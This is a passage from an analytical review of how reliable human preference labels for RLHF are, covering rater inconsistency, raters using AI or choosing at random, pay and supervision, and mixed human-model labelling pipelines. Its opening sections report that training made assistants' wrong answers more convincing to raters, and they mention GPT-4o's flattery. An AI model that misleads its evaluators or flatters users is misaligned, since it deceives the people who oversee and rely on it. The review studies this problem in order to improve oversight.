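Some raters are like that, but the reply doesn't support the original conclusion about the reading task. The team had presented the result as a product of standard training, and a developer who noticed that the assistant couldn't see the text would fix it. The experiment is good evidence for the narrower claim that training makes wrong answers more persuasive when the assistant can't find the truth and the preference model can't check it. The human results also still show how people judge under time pressure. The raters had the full passage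 and still approved about two thirds of the wrong answers. Nobody has repeated the human part with the corrected assistant.

The programming result looks more reliable. The experiment's code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. When Wen and colleagues trained assistants on true correctness instead of simulated rater approval, the assistants became more accurate and their mistakes misled raters far less often.

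### How much does the cost of checking explain?

Raters may judge truth by surface signs when checking it takes a lot of effort, which could explain much of this. If so, people should overlook factual errors more than refusals and choose the truth less reliably when a misconception is harder, and both happened. The explanation also fits the programmers, who could test answers quickly and approved fewer wrong ones than the readers did, although the two groups did different work.

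A direct test would give all raters the same answers but make checking easier for some than for others, and none of these experiments did that. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by how likely a language model rated each misconception to be true, but even a widely believed misconception can be easy to look up.

Some evidence suggests that raters prefer these answers for reasons besides the effort of checking them. Anthropic's raters in 2022 often preferred answers with dead links, which take seconds to check, so instructions and pay may matter as much as the effort of checking. A Chatbot Arena voter who prefers to be told that a quarrel was someone else's fault isn't doing so to avoid research. The GPT-4o update seems closer to that case, because users can recognise flattery without looking anything up and may still click the thumbs-up.

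### What might help raters

The crowdworkers who judged misconceptions had no internet access, so that experiment can't show how much a search would have helped. The programmers could run tests, but they still approved 47.9% of the incorrect programs the assistant wrote after its training. Simple tests helped little because the assistant had been trained to pass tests of that kind. Tools should help most when raters use them to check things that the training reward doesn't already cover.

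People can find the right answers in the reading task if they have enough time, since three to five readers with no time limit established those answers. But reading the whole passage would take each rater about five times as long as the three minutes allowed, so a developer with a fixed budget would get about a fifth as many judgements.

**Better-qualified raters.** Hosking and colleagues found errors that crowdworkers missed, and they recommend using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate. Wen and colleagues used a similar group, experienced programmers who were given practice examples and bonuses for correct verdicts, but the trained assistant still misled them. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to the data from users. Expertise probably helps more with errors an expert can see at once than with errors that would take even an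 expert an hour to find.

Raters can't ignore factual errors as easily when a separate question asks them to mark errors as when they give a single score. But the crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive answers had been asked such a question. Hosking and colleagues also showed raters an answer that belonged to a different request. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither depends on the request. A bad first impression seems to have affected their ratings on every question. The researchers expect precise instructions, examples and training to reduce this effect but not remove it.

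Sharma and colleagues suggest combining several raters' choices for each pair. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of choosing the truth, the majority of five will choose it 84% of the time. If a convincing falsehood lowers each rater's chance to 45%, the majority will choose the truth only 41% of the time. Adding raters therefore helps correct ordinary slips, but it makes the label less accurate when the error is one that fools most people.

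Rewarding correctness itself produced the strongest result in these experiments, making the assistants more accurate and less misleading. To reward correctness when users ask for comments on an argument or advice about a quarrel, developers would first have to agree on what a correct answer is.

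## Whether the same rater gives the same judgement twice

A rater may have no view and choose only because the task requires a choice. Unlike a bias towards long or confident answers, such choices don't reflect a preference that a model can learn. Survey researchers call answers like these non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly from one interview to the next, as if many were answering at random.

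The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people, when asked for a preference, often construct one from whatever considerations come to mind. In 1971 he and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to raters. They sort judgements into four categories.

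| Category | What the rater does | Test | What to do with the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a view | Repeat the same item later | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Builds a view from whatever stands out | Reword the item but keep its meaning | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the answer, the task or the scale | Change the order; look for scores that make no sense | Fix the task or screen the raters |
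| Genuine preference | Reports a view they hold | Check that it survives the other tests and fits their judgements of related items | Train on it |

The tests don't cleanly separate raters who have no view from raters who build a new view each time, because both will change their answers when a question is repeated. Ghafouri and colleagues tell them apart by asking whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content. They also accept that an unstable choice can carry information. A rater who picks answer A 75% of the time has a weak preference, which a developer can reasonably train on.

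### Repeated scores in PRISM

The researchers first looked for cases where the same PRISM rater had scored answers to nearly identical prompts. Of 683 such pairs of scores, 136 (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. But only 65 of those 136 pairs were for identical answers, so in the rest the rater may simply have liked one answer more.

They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from about 44,000 pairs. Each rater held only about six conversations, so most of the pairs must be different answers to the same message, which raters were asked to tell apart.

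Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. One rater had scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 pairs to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to measurement artefacts and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. They classed all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they thought nobody could have a real preference about them. Models are most likely to repeat themselves word for word in small talk, so the 44 pairs are a poor guide to ordinary requests. The pairs also can't be used to estimate how often raters contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

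Some of these pairs may not be retests. After the opening round, Kirk and colleagues showed raters two answers at a time from the same model, which could easily produce the same short reply twice. Several of the published examples are follow-up messages, such as thanks for advice, so the rater probably saw both copies side by side. Anyone who noticed might have scored one and ignored the other. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which would fit an untouched slider if it started in the middle.

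### Harm ratings

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people on Prolific to score 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer them helpfully. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in this dataset. A rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%).

The researchers thought, though, that the two prompts in four of the seven pairs deserved different scores. For example, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the other also asks for a description of the cat's injuries. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of raters gave scores more than 15 points apart, and 17% gave scores more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

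This is better evidence of instability than the PRISM repeats, but it depends on one researcher's decision about which prompts were equivalent. The reactor requests may not be equivalent, since raters gave one an average of 80 and the other 65.

Next, the researchers tested whether inconsistent raters affect the majority's verdict. They measured inconsistency by how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy:

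inconsistency = variance within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores are as spread out within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with below-average ratios, who were more consistent, gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive.

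Alternatively, the ratio may separate raters who judge case by case from raters who judge by topic. Li and colleagues had a language model write the prompts at eleven levels of harm, from innocent to plainly criminal. A rater who followed those levels perfectly would give widely spread scores within each theme and get a ratio near 1. A rater who gave 90 to anything that mentioned weapons would get a low ratio and a high average.

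Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but their detailed figures are lower. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two. They didn't compare these results with drawing from a random half, and Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, for which the majority among five raters can easily change.

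These verdicts are about harm, not helpfulness. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering or reweighting raters this way would improve a preference model.

### Repeated choices

Scores may be less stable than choices. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds noise to each person's ratings because it takes more thought than picking a winner. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, and one answer in each pair was written with access to personal facts about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

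Raters preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight, though with so few pairs the gap could be due to chance. Raters could also judge the two answers about the same, so some of the mismatches may have been ties instead of reversals.

If ties are ignored, the formula for agreement between two raters also applies to one rater asked twice. Raters would match their own earlier choices 68% of the time if they favoured one answer in every pair and chose it 80% of the time, or if they had a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these patterns, because both give three identical choices 52% of the time.

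Raters agreed with each other about as often in the OpenAI project as in the Anthropic project, although the two projects used different material. Some of the disagreement between raters may arise because the same rater doesn't always give the same judgement twice.

### Consistent raters who mean different things

A rater can pass every repeat test and still judge answers by a standard the developer didn't intend. Suppose a user has just lost a job and asks what to do, and three raters compare the answers, each of whom would make the same choice again next week. One takes "helpful" to mean informative and picks the answer that explains unemployment benefits. Another takes it to mean emotionally supportive and picks the kindest answer. The third wants a list of things to do today.

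When the same question measures different things in different people, psychologists call it a failure of measurement invariance. Developers can look for it by interviewing raters, or by finding raters who agree on most items and checking whether one group of them answers a particular item differently. If raters disagree because they interpret "helpful" differently, better instructions might resolve the disagreement. If they share an idea of helpfulness but want different things, developers may need to personalise the assistant.

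### Objections

These raters may not have been paying attention, although Ghafouri and colleagues say the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. Li and colleagues had excluded the eight people who failed any of three checks, and the rest gave clearly harmful prompts an average rating of 92 and clearly harmless ones 7. But someone who loses concentration on one prompt in ten would still pass all three checks 73% of the time.

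A stronger reply is that the inconsistency depended on the content. Only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart on two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% on the reactor requests. Inattention should have affected both. The reply is weaker for PRISM, whose researchers attribute some of the inconsistencies to careless reading.

Others argue that a richer statistical model could account for the noise, for example by giving each rater a parameter, as BA-DPO does. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four categories need different treatment and that the errors tend to go in one direction. The second point isn't convincing, because a leniency parameter could correct for raters who are consistently more permissive. The first is sounder, because no model can determine from one judgement of an item whether the choice came from a weak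 preference or from none.

Averaging over many raters would cancel out many non-attitudes, but not an effect of wording that most raters share. The 15-point gap between the reactor requests is already an average over 91 people. It is also unclear how many raters are needed to average out the random errors, as *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that earlier work had not established how many preference data needs to reach a given level of reliability.

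### Raters under strain

Working conditions might also change a rater's judgements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain, for instance from distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional support over answers that move on to practical advice. The paper is more about lasting distress than ordinary tiredness.

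They have no data on raters. Their evidence that data workers suffer such strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they say there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers. They offer a model of how the effect could spread and a plan for an audit.

In the model, strained raters make a fraction f of the choices, and strain raises the chance of choosing the sympathetic answer by δ, so the overall chance rises by fδ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, values Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose only as illustrations, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the preference model scores the sympathetic answer 0.12 points higher. With the drift penalty of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used in their length experiments, ideal training would multiply that answer's odds by about 20. If strain pushed different raters in different directions, the effects would tend to cancel.

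The most direct part of their audit would check whether raters' choices drift during a session or after many disturbing prompts, allowing for changes in subject and instructions. This requires records that only companies hold. For outsiders, they propose giving models 200 prompts and measuring how soon and how often the answers offer sympathy. They plan a pilot comparing three versions of Tulu 3, an openly released model. They acknowledge that the pilot can test the measurements but not the claim about human raters, because GPT-4o made the newly collected preference judgements for that model.

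### A cheap check

Developers could measure raters' stability at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5–8% of their items again, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session. If a project buys 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a bill of $5,000.

The recommended minimum of 15–20 repeats per rater is too few for deciding whom to exclude. Suppose a developer keeps raters who match their own earlier choice on at least 14 of 20 pairs. A rater who chose at random would pass about 6% of the time, but a rater with the 68% consistency found in the retest would fail about half the time. Pooled across raters, the same repeats would give a good estimate of consistency for the whole dataset.

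Half of the repeated comparisons could swap the positions of the two answers. If raters change their minds more often on the swapped pairs, position is affecting their choices. This can happen even if raters as a group choose each position equally often. The raters in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) showed no overall bias towards either position, but some could still have favoured the first answer while others favoured the second.

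To test whether the wording of the question affects judgements, a developer could ask half the raters which answer is more helpful and the other half which one assists the user more effectively. This needs no extra judgements. Someone who didn't write the questions should check that they mean the same thing.

Raters also need a way to say that they have no preference. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey often changes the pattern of answers a great deal. The option also creates disagreements, because people differ in how readily they use it. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When both people made a definite choice, they agreed well. A rater in a hurry might also overuse the option. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend tracking how often raters use it without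 penalising them for it, since frequent use may point to an ambiguous item or unclear instructions.

A developer with these records could also test whether removing the unstable choices helps. The developer would train one preference model on all the choices and another without the unstable ones, then compare the two models on new pairs that raters had judged the same way twice.

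## Raters who use AI or choose at random

Repeating a comparison tests a rater's consistency only if the rater actually judged it. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media on 22 September 2026, reported that some contractors who rate and improve OpenAI's models had used AI to do the work. The article drew on interviews with three contractors and on internal documents, one of which indicates that the projects can include more than ten thousand people.

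Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it ("I just needed a little boost") and shared what they presented as a dismissal letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which supplies such workers. Mercor replied, without giving numbers, that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

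A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

The documents, the interviews and Mercor's reply are good evidence that raters use AI and that their employers dismiss people for it, but they can't show how many raters do it. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but fifty dismissals would seem like a lot to a colleague and would be only 0.5% of ten thousand people. Contractors also don't hear about raters who weren't caught, and some of those dismissed may have been innocent. The account of sabotage comes from only one person.

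### How often people hand the work to AI

The best-known early estimate is much higher. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) a dollar for each summary of a medical paper's abstract. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written for an earlier study. It classified 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be ChatGPT's, and 15 (33%) when the researchers required 98% confidence. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. Comparing two answers takes only a click, so a rater has less to gain from AI unless the answers are long.

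Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, came closer to measuring ratings. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and work records of 408 people who took paid studies on Prolific and used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the times in the two records to see what people had asked ChatGPT during each of 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it for help at least once, it contributed to 1.0% of submissions, and the rate didn't rise in over three years. Of the assisted submissions, 64% came from 21 people.

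About half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another fixed kind of answer, and 55% involved attitudes, preferences or evaluations, so people sometimes ask a chatbot which option to pick. But the study gives no separate figure for comparing AI answers. The 1% could also be too low, because three quarters of these people also used other chatbots, and the researchers didn't have those histories. Heavy ChatGPT users and people doing longer tasks were more likely to get help, so the rate may be higher among contractors who review long conversations all day.

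An AI agent can also do the whole job without a person. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built one that passed his attention checks. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for such agents on seven platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to people they had met in person, and kept five that these people nearly always passed and ordinary commercial agents often failed. Of the people they had met, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On Prolific 6% of respondents did, a difference that could be chance, and among 100 respondents from MTurk 41% did. A person who pasted in an answer could also fail, so the 41% may include people as well as agents.

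Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% on other platforms. The flagged responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of chatbots. Differences between platforms in the quality of human responses mattered several times more than AI did. Prolific funded the study and did well in it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objected that outsiders can't test Prolific's detection tool. But both studies found MTurk far worse than the rest. Much of Anthropic's 2022 data came from MTurk, though it was collected before ChatGPT was released.

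### What bad labels do to a preference model

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater as someone who either judges a pair of answers carefully or flips a coin. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, the share choosing A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74%. If instead a tenth of raters deliberately reverse their choice, the share is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, also 74%. Reversing some share of the choices always has the same effect on average as randomising twice that share.

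| What raters do | Share choosing A | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| All judge with care | 80% | 1.39 |
| A fifth choose at random | 74% | 1.05 |
| A tenth reverse their choice | 74% | 1.05 |
| A fifth copy a chatbot that picks B | 64% | 0.58 |
| Two fifths copy a chatbot that picks B | 48% | −0.08 |

With enough judgements, raters who choose at random can shrink A's lead but never reverse it, and saboteurs could reverse it only if they were a majority. The contractor who doubted the effect of sabotage was therefore probably right. One saboteur among 200 equally busy raters would lower A's share from 80% to 79.7%. But about 20 people made most of Anthropic's early comparisons, and one saboteur responsible for 4% of the labels would lower it to 77.6%. If a saboteur were the only person rating a specialised subject, there would be no other labels to offset theirs.

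In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect of random choices by reversing labels at random in Anthropic's data before training preference models. Reversing 10% of the labels, equivalent to choosing 20% by coin flip, lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the larger effect on the models' scores. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one.

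When Wu reversed half the labels, leaving only noise, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than picking one at random. But the scores' correlation with length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39. If a model can't learn from raters' choices, its scores may reflect biases that didn't come from those choices.

The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. In Wu's test, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores erased nearly all of what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. A hurried rater who notices obvious winners and guesses at the rest will make mistakes mainly on close pairs. But the rater will get only about half of those guesses wrong, so the damage should be milder than in Wu's test, which reversed every label in the group.

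Raters who copy a chatbot are a different problem because their choices tend to favour the same response. If a share *a* of raters copy a chatbot that picks response B, and a share *x* of the others prefer response A, then A keeps its majority only if (1 − *a*)*x* is more than one half. If 1% of raters copy, as Sehgal and colleagues measured, they could overturn only a near-tie. If a third do, which is the lower estimate for the summaries, they could overturn any majority under 75%.

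These are worst cases, since a chatbot will often agree with the majority. When it does, copying makes the data look better than it is. If a fifth of raters copy a chatbot that picks A, A's share rises to 84% and the agreement rate from 68% to 73%, even though fewer people have judged the answers. Chatbots' shared tastes also show in their writing. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* reports that survey answers written by language models were more alike and more positive than those written by people.

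### Pay and supervision

The MTurk summarisers earned a dollar for about four minutes' work, or roughly $15 an hour. Someone who used a chatbot and finished in one minute would earn $60 an hour. Paying by the hour removes that incentive, but companies that do so often set time targets.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes how this works for data workers in the United States. The organisations surveyed 160 people in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The sample also includes search raters and content moderators as well as people who judge AI answers. For both reasons, the survey's percentages are a poor guide to raters in general. The accounts of how employers calculate pay are more useful, because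 they are specific and workers at different firms describe similar rules.

The median wage was $15 an hour. Of the 69% who had target times for their tasks, more than half said the targets were often too short to do the work accurately. A worker at the contractor Telus said that someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task gets paid for five, which would cut a wage of $14 an hour to $7. A former worker at Outlier had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some Outlier projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and paid nothing.

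Most respondents (86%) said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear, and 31% had been through a suspension, usually without pay. The former Outlier worker, an expert in business, described being marked down by a reviewer who had no such expertise. Managers often suggested that raters do more tasks to raise their average instead of appealing. These conditions give raters good reason to choose whatever a reviewer is likely to approve. The report also describes a policy change at Google in late 2024. Raters had previously skipped answers that needed expertise they lacked, but the new policy encouraged them to rate the parts they understood.

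The survey didn't measure how carefully anyone worked, so the link between these conditions and careless choices is a plausible inference. Low pay can't be the whole explanation, because Sehgal and colleagues found AI help more often in better-paid studies. They also found little financial risk in using it, since workers got paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions. Where the instructions clearly prohibited AI, workers got paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision.

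Liu and colleagues studied how a company should pay raters when it can only partly observe how carefully they work. They considered a fixed bonus for raters who score above a threshold on *n* checked judgements, and pay that rises in proportion to the score. Under both schemes, the company does worse than it would if it could observe care directly. For large *n*, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) with the threshold and 1/*n* with proportional pay. Going from 25 checked judgements to 100 would therefore cut it to about 42% of its size with the threshold, and to 25% with proportional pay. But both schemes reward raters for whatever the check measures, which may not be how carefully they work.

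### Which checks work

Items with known answers are good for catching raters who choose at random, because someone flipping a coin would get at least eight out of ten right only about 5% of the time. But a saboteur or a chatbot can recognise an obvious test item and answer it correctly. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) concludes that AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks. Known-answer items also need a clear winner, so they don't test whether a rater takes care over close pairs.

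Timing is weaker evidence. The reviewers who check OpenAI's contractors look for people who finish very quickly, but some honest raters are fast, and a dishonest one can wait before clicking. Time targets make speed even less informative because they push everyone to hurry.

Reviewers can also check raters' writing for signs of AI. One of the documents that Cox obtained prohibits reviewers from using GPTZero or any other AI detector because such tools "are not reliable". That seems reasonable, since GPTZero caught only six of ten ChatGPT summaries when Veselovsky and colleagues tried it. Reviewers instead look for repeated words and AI-style punctuation, and judge the overall pattern. They mustn't tell raters why they suspect them, which makes cheating harder but also leaves innocent raters unable to defend themselves.

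The share of accused raters who are innocent depends heavily on how common AI use is. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of AI-assisted work and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. If raters used AI for 30% of the work, 11% of the flags would be wrong, but if they used it for only 1%, 85% would be wrong.

A rater's click has no writing style that could reveal AI use. A rater can ask a chatbot which answer is better, choose that one, and explain the choice in their own words. Even an honest explanation is weak evidence that the rater weighed the two answers. Wu had 50 people on Prolific compare AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and their explanations in those cases were as long as the genuine ones and took as much time to write.

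Scoring raters by how often they agree with each other can penalize honest minority views. Suppose that on questions of taste, 80% of raters always prefer brief answers and 20% always prefer detailed ones. A rater from the majority will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 80% of the time, someone choosing at random 50% of the time, and a careful rater from the minority only 20% of the time. A developer who dismisses the lowest scorers will remove the careful minority first and keep raters who choose at random or copy a chatbot that picks brief answers.

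Checking agreement with existing labels is also a slow way to tell careful raters from careless ones. Wu's participants matched the existing labels in Anthropic's data 56.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from choosing at random. If that is typical of careful raters, a test that passes 80% of them but only 5% of random raters would need about 400 pairs per person. Scoring agreement only on pairs with a clear winner would be faster, and fairer to raters with unusual tastes, who can still recognise an answer that ignores the question.

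Liu and colleagues propose checking raters against their own earlier choices, which doesn't penalise unusual tastes. If careful raters repeat their choice 90% of the time, eight repeated pairs are enough for an equally strict test. If they repeat it 68% of the time, as in the small retest of choices about ChatGPT answers, the test needs about 50 pairs. A rater who always asks the same chatbot would probably pass easily.

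Because a few people do most of the cheating, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies. Leaving out the 21 heaviest AI users lowered the share of AI-assisted submissions from 1.0% to 0.4%. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, suggest recruiting broadly for a first study and inviting only those who do well to the main study. For preference data, the first study should use clear-cut items and repeats, since selecting people for agreement would again remove the dissenters. A developer who records who made each choice can also have other people rejudge a dismissed rater's pairs.

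## Combining human labels with labels from models

A rater who secretly asks a chatbot which answer is better gives the developer a model's judgement in place of a person's. Many developers now use model judgements openly and save people for the work that models do badly. In 2025 Skywork AI released eight preference models built this way, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million for training. Over 99% of the pairs contain text that a language model wrote.

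### How the Skywork pipeline works

Language models first wrote notes on each pair in a starting pool. The notes gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge that particular pair. Fewer than 20 trained raters, including some of the researchers, then checked a selection of pairs and corrected the notes. They had to check facts with a search engine, and they had a language model run any code. They could ask chatbots for help but were not allowed to let one make the decision.

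Each judgement took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost 10 to 70 cents. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human labels in total.

Few of these labels went directly into training. They mainly served to test the preference model and to show language models how to judge. The team worked in eight rounds:

1. They trained a preference model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on pairs that people had labelled.
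2. They looked for new pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. Each wrong prediction brought in eight new pairs. A correct prediction made with probability p brought in 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a hesitant 0.6 brought in four and a confident 0.9 brought in one.
3. Several language models labelled the new pairs. Each prompt included up to eight similar pairs with their human labels. The team took each model's most common answer over repeated attempts, then combined the models' answers.

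A second stage filtered the tens of millions of remaining pairs without further human work. The team trained another preference model only on human-checked pairs. They kept a pair if its existing label matched this model's choice and also matched the choice of either the best preference model from the first stage or the language models. They discarded about 14 million pairs. For the eighth preference model, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of the discarded pairs and trained on those as well. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

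### Quality and quantity

The researchers tested an early version of the data, with 16 million pairs, to separate the effect of checking labels from the effect of adding more. The table shows average scores on tests of preference models.

| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unfiltered | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
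| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

More data helped only when people, or models guided by people, had checked it. Adding another 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the starting model. But 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of the data, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

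Human labels weren't automatically better, though. In a separate experiment, the same raters labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. Their labels raised the preference model's score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had the notes, and by 3.2 points when they had the notes, search engines and chatbots. The three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, so the unaided raters may have added nothing.

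Most of the test labels came from models or automatic checks, so the test favours raters who can look up the right answer. But the finished 8-billion-parameter model also predicted 77.3% of people's votes on Chatbot Arena, compared with 64.2% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, so the gain isn't limited to questions of fact.

### Resistance to style

RM-Bench tests whether a preference model can ignore style. The two answers in each pair differ slightly in content, and in the hardest version the wrong answer has the better style.

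| Preference model | Styles match | Wrong answer has better style |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier 70-billion-parameter model | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork, 0.6 billion | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork, 8 billion, based on Qwen | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork, 8 billion, based on Llama | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The best of these results is a large improvement, but the data can't be the only reason for it, because all three Skywork models were trained on the same 26 million pairs.

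A preference model that resists one kind of style may also still reward others. The preference models that Fein and colleagues found to favour users' wrong suggestions include three from this series. They also measured how much an answer reads like the work of a particular language model, by comparing the probability that model assigned to it with the probabilities several others assigned. The preference models' scores correlated weakly with this resemblance, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. An assistant could therefore score slightly higher by writing like a language model whose style the preference model rewards. Automatic labelling may not be the cause, since the correlation was just as strong in an older preference model.

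### Sending people the doubtful pairs

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair, then fitted a preference model to its labels. They ranked the pairs by how far the preference model scored the response GPT-4o preferred above the other one. If most labels are right, the scores will tend to contradict the isolated mistakes, so these collect at the bottom of the ranking. The team reversed the labels at the very bottom and sent the pairs just above them to people. They trained the next preference model on the pairs near the top and on the pairs people had labelled, which they repeated several times to give them more weight.

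On Anthropic's data, human labels for a selected 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, while the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised it by only about one point. On summaries of Reddit posts, human labels for a selected 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%, while labeling random pairs raised it by about two points.

An accuracy of 89.6% is surprisingly high, because a much larger preference model predicted only about 72% of the crowdworkers' choices in Anthropic's data. The labels treated as human in this test were probably more consistent than the original ones. Ordinary raters contradict each other more, so with their labels the method might be less able to distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion.

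Xu and colleagues also trained assistants on the resulting labels. On Anthropic's data, the assistant trained on mixed labels beat the starting model in 58.1% of comparisons, while one trained entirely on human labels won 55.7% and one trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2%. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the comparisons, so people might not have agreed that mixed labels were best.

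Both pipelines leave out many pairs that are hard to judge. Xu and colleagues dropped pairs from the middle of the ranking, where GPT-4o's labels were likely to be right only slightly more than half the time. Skywork's raters began with objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues noticed that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the preference model tended to learn superficial cues such as formatting. Discarding those pairs avoids this, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss minority preferences.

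### Simulating a particular rater

If a model could predict what each person would choose, developers could represent people with unusual tastes without asking them about every pair. Kirk and colleagues tested this alongside the experiment in which returning PRISM participants compared four models. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographic details and their descriptions of their values and ideal assistant. In one version it read the participant's real conversations before ranking the four models, and in the other it held its own conversations first.

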